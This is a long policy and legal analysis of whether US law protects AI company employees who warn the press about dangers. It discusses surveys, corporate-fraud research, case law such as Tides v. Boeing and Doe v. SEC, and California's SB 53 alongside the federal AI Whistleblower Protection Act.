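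There is decent evidence that employees raise concerns inside the company first. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of people who received whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the matter internally. These people gave tips that led to successful enforcement, so they may have been more careful than most.

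Internal reporting also seems to be useful when companies take it seriously. In a 2020 study of US public companies, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more reports through their internal whistleblowing systems had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This makes it less plausible that a large number of reports simply indicates a bad company. But they did not test whether the threat of publicity makes managers respond better, and the argument depends on that.

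Without outside pressure, some AI companies may not build good internal whistleblowing channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group asked the company's employees about support for such channels. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats OpenAI's latest dismissals as a warning against self-policing.

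Critics can answer that the threat of publicity would damage the trust that safety work depends on. Researchers need to write down half-formed worries and bad test results, and they may stop if these notes could appear in a newspaper. Managers may respond by sharing test results with fewer people, which makes it less likely that anyone will notice a problem.

The mechanism is plausible, but it could apply to regulators as well as the press. The Meta researchers' lawyers cite a 2023 exchange in which a company lawyer advised a researcher to avoid collecting data that showed children using Meta's virtual-reality devices, "due to regulatory concerns". If fear of regulators can have this effect, the objection also counts against protecting confidential reports to officials, which most critics of public disclosure support.

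AI workers may already be reluctant to speak candidly inside their companies. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity. The exact figures deserve little weight because the question was so broad that it covered both an engineer who let an inflated accuracy figure pass and one who said nothing about a possible weapon. "AI workers" may also include many people who have never worked at a leading company.

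Wilson and colleagues quote respondents to an anonymous survey of AI employees. One expected using official channels to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know of any government channel and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A third thought that anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective route for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel if one existed. The quotations do not show how common these views are among AI staff.

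AIWI and Coventry University have designed a better-targeted survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what employees know about disclosure channels and what stops them from speaking up. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the researchers include questions about industry details to screen out impostors.

If fear of blacklisting is as common as Movchan's figures suggest, a new law would help less than its supporters hope. A court can order a company to pay a dismissed engineer or return their shares, but it can do much less about other companies that quietly decide not to hire that person.

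### Rivals and trade secrets

LawAI gives two reasons for caution about broad protection, one of which concerns competitors. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced AI models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. These might include a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. Companies would have less reason to pay for research, because competitors would soon have the results.

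This is a good objection to a law that doesn't limit who may receive the information. It is weaker against a law that protects only warnings to the public about serious dangers, since giving files to a new employer is not such a warning. But publication could harm the company even more, because every competitor would get the secret for free. So a law would need to limit what an employee may reveal as well as whom they may tell.

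Wilson and colleagues think the fear of losing trade secrets may be overblown. A company's method for testing a model might be a trade secret, but the finding that the model is dangerous may well not be, and the employee can often report that alone. They also say that few whistleblowers are known to have harmed a company by revealing its secrets, and that in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. They mention Theranos, whose whistleblowers revealed that its blood-testing technology did not work.

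Wilson and colleagues would let employees disclose trade secrets only to oversight bodies, not to the public. LawAI similarly suggests protecting only reports to a designated government office if companies are worried about their secrets.

It is difficult to decide whether to protect disclosure when the evidence for a warning is itself a trade secret. An employee who says that a model failed its safety tests, without showing the results, is much easier to contradict than Frances Haugen, who had copied internal documents. If the law protects employees when they make a claim but not when they publish the evidence for it, they will be safer but less convincing. Allowing them to publish the evidence would sometimes reveal information that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

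### Dangerous information and national security

LawAI also worries that publication could endanger the public. An employee who reveals how a model helped to design a weapon might enable criminals or foreign governments to design one too.

Employees should usually be able to describe a danger without explaining how to reproduce it. The public can learn that a model gives effective help with biological weapons, and that the company released it anyway, without seeing the prompts or the answers. AI companies do something similar themselves, as OpenAI did when it announced the Hugging Face break-in.

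But knowing that a danger exists can help an attacker. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main federal bill, would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal a company's models. If an employee reports such a weakness to an official, the company can fix it quietly, but if the employee tells a newspaper first, even in general terms, thieves learn that there is a weakness to look for. An employee may also misjudge which details are harmless, especially if the risk is biological and the employee is a software engineer. Someone may also steal documents that the employee has given to a journalist.

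Gitau and colleagues favour protecting public disclosure under certain conditions, but would exclude classified information. This exclusion would solve only part of the problem, because governments decide what to classify and have not yet reviewed many of the discoveries AI companies make. A new way of attacking power stations, for example, could be extremely dangerous to publish even if it were not classified. There is therefore a good case for a separate limit on disclosing information that would help people cause harm, whether or not it is classified or a trade secret.

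### Effects on investigations and sources

Publicity can interfere with an official investigation because people who learn they are under suspicion may destroy records or agree on a story before anyone questions them. Investigators can often learn more if the company does not know they are looking.

Gitau and colleagues worry instead that reporting through the usual channels could lead to concealment of evidence. Their proposal would protect public disclosure when an employee reasonably believes this would happen. Once a newspaper has published a document, the company can no longer conceal it. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether an investigation is under way. If the practice is legal, there may be no investigation that public disclosure could harm.

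Contact with journalists can also hurt the employee without informing the public. In CJR's *The Whistleblower's Dilemma* (2020), the former federal prosecutor Ankush Khardori recalls that a reporter asked the Justice Department about a critical memo Khardori had written and mentioned having a copy. The department suspended him while it investigated whether he had leaked the memo, which he denies. The news agency never ran the story. A legal right to speak to the press would not have prevented the reporter's mistake, though it might have made the suspension harder to defend.

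### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best-known statistics on who exposes corporate misconduct come from finance research. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the US between 1996 and 2004. They kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

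Employees exposed 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%. Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%.

We can't tell from the study how many frauds came to light because an employee spoke to a journalist, so it supports disclosure to the press less than it appears to. The researchers credited the media with a case only if the article cited no source, whether named or anonymous. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually known as the Enron whistleblower. They also admit that an employee may have secretly tipped off whoever appeared to discover a fraud.

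Its findings about employees are more directly useful. The whistleblower was not individually identified in 45% of the cases that employees exposed. Of those who were named, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of healthcare, and the researchers attribute the difference to a federal law that gives whistleblowers 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers from people who defraud it. In their 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues reported that these rewards improved detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

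By contrast, they found no sign that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. This suggests that legal protection alone may not bring people forward, but their data end only two years after Congress passed the Act, when many employees may not have known about it and few courts had applied it.

In later work, the same researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They studied former clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen, whose collapse after the Enron scandal led to closer scrutiny of those companies. So even with auditors, a regulator and a financial press, most fraud seems to go undetected.

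Some of this should carry over to AI. Employees in both fields learn about problems through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for them. Retaliation is likely to discourage them from speaking up in much the same way. But reporters depend more on insiders in AI than in finance. They can investigate a fraud using company accounts and share prices, but they have much less to work with when the evidence is an unpublished test on a company's servers.

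The evidence from fraud cases is least applicable to AI on the question of whether warnings are reliable. Fraud has already happened, and an investigator can usually establish it from records. A warning about AI is often a forecast that experts disagree about, and it may be reasonable even if the harm never occurs. Also, in all 216 cases the researchers thought something had probably gone wrong, so the study has no count of employees who raised false alarms.

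### False and premature alarms

A false alarm can delay a useful product, damage innocent people's reputations and draw attention away from real dangers. A premature warning can have similar effects if the company would have fixed the problem before release. Protecting public disclosure will presumably lead to more false alarms and premature warnings, along with more true warnings. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how large the harms are and how reliable the warnings are.

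Suppose that employees come across 200 worrying practices at AI companies, of which 10 are dangerous. They publicly disclose 8 of the dangerous practices and, by mistake, 19 of the 190 harmless ones. The 19 false alarms cost $20 million each, or $380 million in total. In 4 of the 8 real cases, publicity prevents harm that a confidential report would not have prevented. Public disclosure is worthwhile if those 4 harms would have cost more than $95 million each ($380 million divided by 4).

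The table varies how often employees are mistaken and whether people still listen to them. All the numbers are invented.

| Scenario | False alarms | Total cost of false alarms | Harms prevented | Break-even size of each harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees raise the alarm about 10% of harmless practices | 19 | $380 million | 4 | $95 million |
| Employees raise the alarm about 40% of harmless practices | 76 | $1.52 billion | 4 | $380 million |
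| As above, but the public has started to ignore warnings | 76 | $1.52 billion | 1 | $1.52 billion |

Supporters of a right to warn can argue that AI harms might be so large that many false alarms are worth tolerating. This argument holds only while the public still takes warnings seriously. If each harm would cost $1 billion, it holds in the second scenario, where about nine in ten warnings are false, but fails in the third, because people have stopped responding to true warnings as well as false ones.

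A law can make warnings more reliable without banning public disclosure. A reasonable-belief standard withholds protection from careless accusations. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill's requirement of a "substantial and specific danger" would probably exclude fears of highly speculative future harms. A last-resort rule gives a manager or official the chance to correct a mistaken employee before the story reaches a newspaper. Each of these requirements will also stop or delay some true warnings, and the delay matters most when the danger is imminent.

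Khardori points out that most federal government employees already have legal protection when they take a disclosure directly to the public, unless the information is classified or a law prohibits its release. Gitau and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it unprecedented in the US to let employees do this. The accuracy of federal employees' public warnings would be a better guide to the risk of false alarms than any study of corporate fraud.

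## When US law protects an employee who talks to the press

Whether US law protects employees from being fired for talking to a journalist depends mainly on who employs them and on the exact wording of the relevant statute. Government employees have fairly strong protection, but employees of private companies have it only where a statute provides it. Most statutes that might help AI company staff list the people an employee may tell and leave out the press.

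### Government employees

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech, even as an employer. In Pickering v. Board of Education (1968), an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for writing to a local newspaper to criticise how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled for him. Some of his claims were false, but nobody had shown that he knew this or was reckless about whether they were true.

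The Court later held in Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006) that this protection does not cover what employees say as part of their official duties. It therefore did not cover a prosecutor's memo to his supervisors questioning the basis for a search warrant. As a result, the First Amendment can protect a letter to a newspaper more readily than a memo to a supervisor, while most whistleblower statutes do the opposite.

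Federal employees also have the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers "any disclosure" of information that the employee reasonably believes shows lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress did not specify who must receive the disclosure, so telling a newspaper can count. *Talking to the Press*, a case list from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, cites a 2001 appeals decision, Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management, for the reasoning that telling the press is an indirect way of reaching someone who can fix the problem.

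The best-known test of the Act involved Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal. In July 2003 he attended a briefing about a possible hijacking plot. A few days later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas, where he worked. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels, and an agent in the inspector general's office told him nothing could be done. MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. Members of Congress objected, and the TSA reversed them within 24 hours. The agency later learned that he was the source and fired him in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information.

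The Act does not protect public disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", or disclosures of information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign affairs. TSA regulations prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but in Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that an agency's own regulation did not count as "law" under this exception. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the statute, so it presumably meant something narrower when it wrote "law" alone. A broader reading would also have let an agency remove the protection by writing a rule. The two dissenting justices thought the prohibition came from Congress, because a statute had instructed the TSA to make the regulations.

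MacLean took his concerns to a supervisor and the inspector general before he called the reporter. A last-resort rule would have required this, but the Act did not. For information that employees may not make public, such as classified material, the Act instead protects disclosures to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles federal whistleblower cases.

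Another federal case shows how the Act can protect a press disclosure about a danger that breaks no law. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that her force was short of officers and that a busy parkway often had two on patrol instead of the recommended four. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court said that whether a danger is "substantial and specific" depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how bad it would be. In 2010, it ruled that her warning about the parkway qualified.

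Under this test, an employee could more easily defend a warning that a model about to be released helps people make weapons than a warning that AI systems may escape control in ten years. The second harm could be far worse, but it is harder to prove likely or imminent.

Suppose a government scientist and a company engineer test a model together and find that it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. If they tell a newspaper about the result, the Act may well protect the scientist, but it does not cover the engineer. The scientist would still need to be careful about which details to disclose, because the Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal statute, forbids federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without legal authority.

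### Why the First Amendment does not bind a private employer

The First Amendment restrains only the government. A private company that fires an engineer for giving an interview does not violate the engineer's constitutional rights, however important the subject.

Doing a lot of business with the government does not usually change this. In Rendell-Baker v. Kohn (1982), a private school that got at least 90% of its income from public funds had dismissed staff after they opposed its policies. The Supreme Court held that the school was still a private employer, because the government had not made or compelled the decision to dismiss them. An AI company with large defence contracts would probably be in the same position. The engineer might have a constitutional claim if officials had pressed the company to make the dismissal.

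Connecticut has extended free-speech protection to private-sector employees by statute, except for speech that substantially interferes with the employee's work or working relationships. Most states have no such rule, so an engineer in California or New York needs to look for a whistleblower statute.

A federal statute comes close to covering warnings about dangerous AI, because it protects government contractors' employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the press is not among the permitted recipients, which include members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement and certain managers. It is also uncertain whether the statute would cover a danger unrelated to the company's government contract.

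### Two auditors at Boeing

The leading case on private employees and the press is Tides v. Boeing. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann checked Boeing's compliance with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate-fraud law. According to *Whistleblowers not protected for leaks to the media*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, each had complained to managers about deficiencies in the company's auditing. In April 2007 a reporter from the Seattle Post-Intelligencer contacted them, and both eventually gave company information to the newspaper. The leak broke Boeing's rules on talking to the media, and the company investigated it and dismissed both men.

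Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who provides information about certain kinds of fraud, or causes someone else to provide it, to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. In *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, the auditors argued that a newspaper article might eventually cause information to reach Congress or a regulator. This is close to the reasoning in Huffman, but it failed because the statute listed the recipients. In 2011 Judge Silverman wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, that "Leaks to the media are not protected." He reasoned that Congress could have put the media on the list if it had wanted to protect such leaks. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, as Arnold notes in *SOX Whistleblower Protections Do Not Extend to Employees Disclosing Information*.

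Sarbanes-Oxley can protect complaints like those the auditors made to their managers, but it did not protect the auditors because Boeing dismissed them for something else. An AI company employee who reports a fraud internally and then calls a journalist would face the same problem, because the company could argue that it was punishing the employee only for calling the journalist.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto point out that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a second clause of Sarbanes-Oxley could protect employees who talk to the press. The clause protects employees who assist in a fraud proceeding that someone has filed or is about to file, and it does not list who must receive the information. An employee might argue that talking to a journalist assisted such a proceeding. That argument seems weak unless a case has been filed or soon will be, and most sources talk to journalists well before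 then.

The firm also says Tides "broke with most precedent". It cites Labor Department decisions that protected press contact under environmental and nuclear safety laws, a 1982 federal court decision that did the same under workplace-safety law, and Wrighten v. Metropolitan Hospitals (1984), which concerned a press conference about discrimination. But these laws are worded more broadly than Sarbanes-Oxley. Title VII, the employment-discrimination law in Wrighten, protects anyone who has "opposed" an unlawful practice, which a person can do at a press conference. The Ninth Circuit decided both Wrighten and Tides, and the difference in wording explains the different results fairly well. The firm is not neutral, since one of its partners, Stephen Kohn, had argued on the auditors' side.

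The older decisions are still useful to people drafting new laws because they show that a statute can protect press contact without mentioning the press. They help today's AI employees much less, since an engineer could use them to defend a newspaper interview about discrimination or hazards at work, but probably not one about a model's danger to the public.

### Digital Realty and the Dodd-Frank Act

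The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a second set of protections for people who report securities violations. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it lets employees sue without first complaining to the Labor Department and collect twice their lost pay if they win.

In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court made these remedies harder to get. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, reported suspected violations to senior managers, and the company dismissed him before he told the SEC. The Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has provided information to the SEC.

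So a person who has told only a journalist is not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank either. An employee who told the SEC first would qualify as a whistleblower, and the company could not dismiss them for that report or for an internal report that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. But the company could still say it was punishing them for the press interview, which neither law clearly protects.

### Speaking together about working conditions

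The National Labor Relations Act protects some press contact by private-sector employees even when they do not report a violation. It lets employees act together to improve their pay and conditions, with or without a union, including by taking their case to the press. It does not cover supervisors or managers, so it excludes many senior researchers who run teams.

The speech must also relate to the employees' own interests at work. In Jefferson Standard (1953), technicians in a dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal, treating the leaflets as disloyalty to the employer.

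Several OpenAI employees who told a newspaper that their exit agreements threatened their shares would therefore have had a good argument under this law, if they were not managers. Their argument would have been much weaker if they had said that the company's next model could help terrorists. They might have argued that the danger also affected their own safety, or that the company was making them work in a way they considered reckless. But the closer a public statement comes to simply attacking the employer's product, the more it resembles the leaflets.

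### General whistleblower statutes in three states

The table compares three general state statutes on the dangers they cover and the people an employee may tell.

| Statute | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Who may receive the disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | No | A government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over the employee, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, or a public body holding an inquiry |
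| New York Labor Law § 740 | Yes, if it is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | A supervisor or a public body, such as a legislature, court, regulator or police force |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, since January 2025, if it is a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A supervisor, officer or board member, a government or law enforcement agency, or a court or other public proceeding |

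None of the three statutes lists the press. A New York employee could argue that a newspaper interview was a way of "objecting" to a dangerous practice, which the statute also protects, but relying on this would be risky because the clause on disclosures names supervisors and public bodies. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto cite Pacheco v. Waldrop (2015), in which a federal court in Kentucky held that a state whistleblower statute did not protect a disclosure to the media. They warn that even when federal law protects an employee's contact with the press, the employee can lose by bringing the claim under state law.

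New York has something like a last-resort rule, but the last resort is the government rather than the press. Before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. The employee can skip this step if there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, if the practice could endanger a child, if they fear physical harm to someone, or if they reasonably believe that a supervisor would destroy or conceal evidence, or already knows and will not act. These exceptions resolve some questions that the 2024 right-to-warn letter left open, including what to do when a danger would arrive before an internal process could finish.

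States also differ on the standard an employee's belief must meet. California and New York require the belief to be reasonable, while Illinois requires only that the employee hold it in good faith, which is easier to satisfy.

California's § 1102.5 also has an exception for employers who act against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade-secret information. A company could use this exception against an employee who reported a real violation but sent too much material with the report. Another California provision, § 232.5, bars employers from punishing staff who disclose information about their working conditions. It does not restrict who may receive the information, so it can cover disclosures to a newspaper, but it too excludes trade secrets and other proprietary information.

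### Rewards for media-first whistleblowers

US law treats protection against retaliation separately from eligibility for a reward. A whistleblower who is denied a reward can still have a good claim under a whistleblower statute for being fired in retaliation, and one who receives millions of dollars can have no remedy for being fired. Courts have recently said much more about whether whistleblowers who go to the press first can receive rewards than about whether they are protected.

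Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The whistleblower must have "voluntarily" given the SEC "original information".

In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, an anonymous man's case depended on how the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, interpreted the word "voluntarily" (Rogers, 2026).

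1. Doe told the news media about misconduct at a large company. SEC staff read the resulting reports and opened an investigation.
2. A few days after the disclosure, a congressional committee asked Doe for an interview and documents. He cooperated on several occasions.
3. In the following months the SEC contacted him too, and he gave its staff an interview.
4. More than eleven months after the SEC first contacted him, he submitted his information on its official form.
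5. The SEC penalised the company, and Doe applied for a reward. In March 2023 the SEC refused.

The SEC accepted that his information was original and had led to the successful case. But under its rules, a submission is voluntary only if the person makes it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask for information on the subject. These authorities include Congress, other federal agencies and state attorneys general. Someone who goes to one of them first can still qualify with the SEC, but the rules give no such credit for going to a newspaper.

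In April 2026 the court decided that the SEC could keep this rule, and it published its opinion on 1 May. Doe had pointed out that Dodd-Frank's definition of "original information" allows for information that has appeared in the news, if the whistleblower was its source. Rogers answered that that definition concerns where the information came from, while "voluntarily" concerns how it reached the SEC. The SEC also had information-sharing arrangements with the authorities on its list, but not with the press.

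Doe also argued that the rule discouraged people from talking to journalists and so raised a First Amendment problem. The court called this a false premise. The SEC had refused him because he did not come forward before officials contacted him, and would have done so even if he had never spoken to the press. He was free to tell the SEC first, or to tell the SEC and a journalist at the same time.

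This description of the rule is correct, but the rule is still harder on people who talk to journalists, because a news report can prompt officials to start asking questions. The source may then have only a few days before a letter arrives, as Doe did, and may not know that a reward programme exists. Doe says nobody told him about it until he hired new lawyers.

Doe won on a narrower point. The SEC can exempt people from its rules when this would be in the public interest, and Doe had pointed to earlier cases where it waived the voluntariness requirement. The SEC dismissed his request in a footnote that restated the purpose of the rule. The court held that this explanation was inadequate, cancelled the refusal and sent the request back to the SEC, which might now grant the exemption or refuse it again with better reasons.

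A week after the Doe opinion became public, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, rejected another woman's claim in *Jane Doe v. SEC* (2026). She had reported misconduct inside her company, which passed her allegations to the government. This led to a penalty, but she gave the SEC nothing herself until the case was over. The SEC's rules let an employee who reports internally preserve a claim by giving the SEC the same information within 120 days, a grace period that an employee who goes to a journalist first doesn't get. The woman missed the deadline, and the court upheld the SEC's refusal to exempt her.

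A source who stays anonymous may have more time, because officials cannot easily contact someone they have not identified. But waiting is risky, because the information must also have led to the penalty. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports a September 2026 ruling against a man who had told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but did not take the information to the SEC until its investigation was well under way. Jones (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers*, says the judges split two to one and that an SEC official had urged the journalist to have the man file a complaint. Jones is campaigning over her own dismissal as a whistleblower, but if she is right about the official, the SEC knew the man existed and wanted to hear from him.

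The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC* describes similar claims before another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. The claimants had published their reports before sending them to the SEC. The SEC found the published versions on its own and refused to pay because it had not opened the investigation in response to the official forms.

Schepis (2025), in *Don't Forget to Tip the Tipster*, argues that the SEC should reward whistleblowers who go to the media first and later cooperate. She notes that many of them are engineers or computer specialists who know little about the official channels, which would also describe most AI researchers. A rule can't encourage people to report early if they haven't heard of it. Schepis used to work at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represents John Doe, but this point does not depend on her connection to the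 case.

The SEC's best reply is that an early confidential tip lets it investigate before the company knows. Paying people who went to the press first would weaken the incentive to give the SEC such a tip. A compromise would be to give these people a fixed period to file with the SEC, perhaps the same 120 days that internal reporters get, even if officials have already contacted them. This would still reward early reporting, but would no longer penalise sources when officials follow up quickly on a news story.

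Congress has designed other reward programmes differently. The tax authority's programme has no voluntariness requirement, as Rogers acknowledged. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a source who first alerted the government through the press may be able to claim a reward under that programme and several others, including those for fraud against the government and for vehicle safety. The source would have to prove that they gave the information to the media and that the government relied on the report. The firm admits that very few cases have tested these provisions.

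The rulings on rewards are also in some tension with Tides. The D.C. Circuit told Doe that he could have gone to the SEC and the press on the same day. An employee who did that could qualify for a reward, but under Tides the employer could still fire them for talking to the journalist.

Doe asked for more time to take his case to the Supreme Court, and on 3 September the Chief Justice gave him until 20 November 2026 to file, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *John Doe, Applicant v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). He planned to raise a question about judicial deference to agencies, not about the press. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Doe (2026), in *Application Directed to the Honorable John G. Roberts, Jr. for an Extension*, argues that the D.C. Circuit should have applied this change to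 his case, which was already pending. The D.C. Circuit had refused to consider whether "voluntarily" means "willingly" because he had not made that argument to the SEC. If the Supreme Court agreed with him, a court might then have to decide whether someone who talks to a journalist, and then willingly answers every question from officials, has come forward voluntarily.

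## AI whistleblower laws and bills, and whom they let employees tell

None of the main US laws and bills written for AI employees protects someone who tells a journalist about a danger. They protect only employees who warn a manager or an official, but they cover some dangers that break no law, which most older statutes don't.

California's law is the only one of these measures in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The main federal proposal is Senate bill S. 1792, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The table compares the bill with the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Articles from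 spring 2025 often describe an earlier draft of SB 53, which had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of the final law's 50.

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only a few companies meet this definition.

| | SB 53 (California, in force) | S. 1792 (federal, proposed) |
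|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | A violation of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let someone steal an advanced AI system |
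| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation and attorney's fees, on top of what other state laws provide | The job back, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs |
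| Can they sign the rights away? | The company may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents a protected disclosure | No, and the company cannot require arbitration first |

### Catastrophic risk in California's law

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human supervision in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

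An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from such a risk, but does not have to wait for a disaster or prove that one is coming. They would probably have reasonable cause if the company released a model after its own tests showed that it could help someone make a biological weapon, even if the release was legal.

SB 53's single-incident rule excludes harms that happen to one person at a time. If a chatbot encouraged thousands of teenagers to harm themselves, the total harm might far exceed the threshold even though each incident fell far below it. The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had worried about protections for children, and SB 53 would probably not have covered that concern unless the company had also broken the transparency rules. S. 1792 might have covered it, because it sets no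 minimum number of victims.

### Which employees qualify, and what the others can do

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected employees in general, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risks. Amendments in September 2025 restricted the new protection to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the amendments appeared so late that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The analysis listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while several trade associations opposed the bill or would unless legislators changed it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

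SB 53's restriction matters because people outside safety teams also notice dangers. Someone in David Robinson's former job, leading the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, would almost certainly qualify, but a pretraining researcher, as Jacob Coxon was, probably would not. The law also does not mention former employees, and most of the AI staff who have warned the public had already resigned.

"Illusion" is too strong, though, because employees who don't qualify can still report violations of law under Labor Code § 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right for violations of its own rules. The late amendments therefore mainly hurt employees outside safety roles who want to report a danger that breaks no law.

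SB 53 also outlaws some dangerous practices that used to be legal. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a company skips a test that it promised in its framework, it has broken the law, and any of its employees can report this to the government.

This partly follows the advice of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts convened by Newsom published in June 2025. The report noted that a company might release a model in breach of its own policy, and create a clear risk, without violating any existing law. It suggested that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith warnings. SB 53 protects warnings that a company has breached its published framework, but not warnings that it has breached its unpublished rules.

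The company also decides how much its framework promises. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the framework of Elon Musk's company xAI as "barebones", with only cursory and general descriptions of how the company handles risk. An employee will find it harder to point to a violation of a vague framework than of a detailed one.

### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires companies above the $500 million threshold to let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for a report to the attorney general. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom the report accuses.

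*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights. The monthly update is probably the most useful part of the law, because a company that ignores a report breaks the law. But the company can still investigate, disagree and do nothing, and the employee's next step is then to go to the attorney general or a federal authority.

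The channel that SB 53 requires would not have satisfied the signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter, because it does not reach regulators or an independent expert organisation. By their standard, employees of a company that offered only that channel could still go to the press.

Protection can also depend on which government office an employee contacts. SB 53 created a system for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law's whistleblower section does not list that office among the recipients of protected reports. An employee who used the public form to report a danger that broke no law might therefore have no protection, though the same report to the attorney general could be protected.

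### What the federal bill covers

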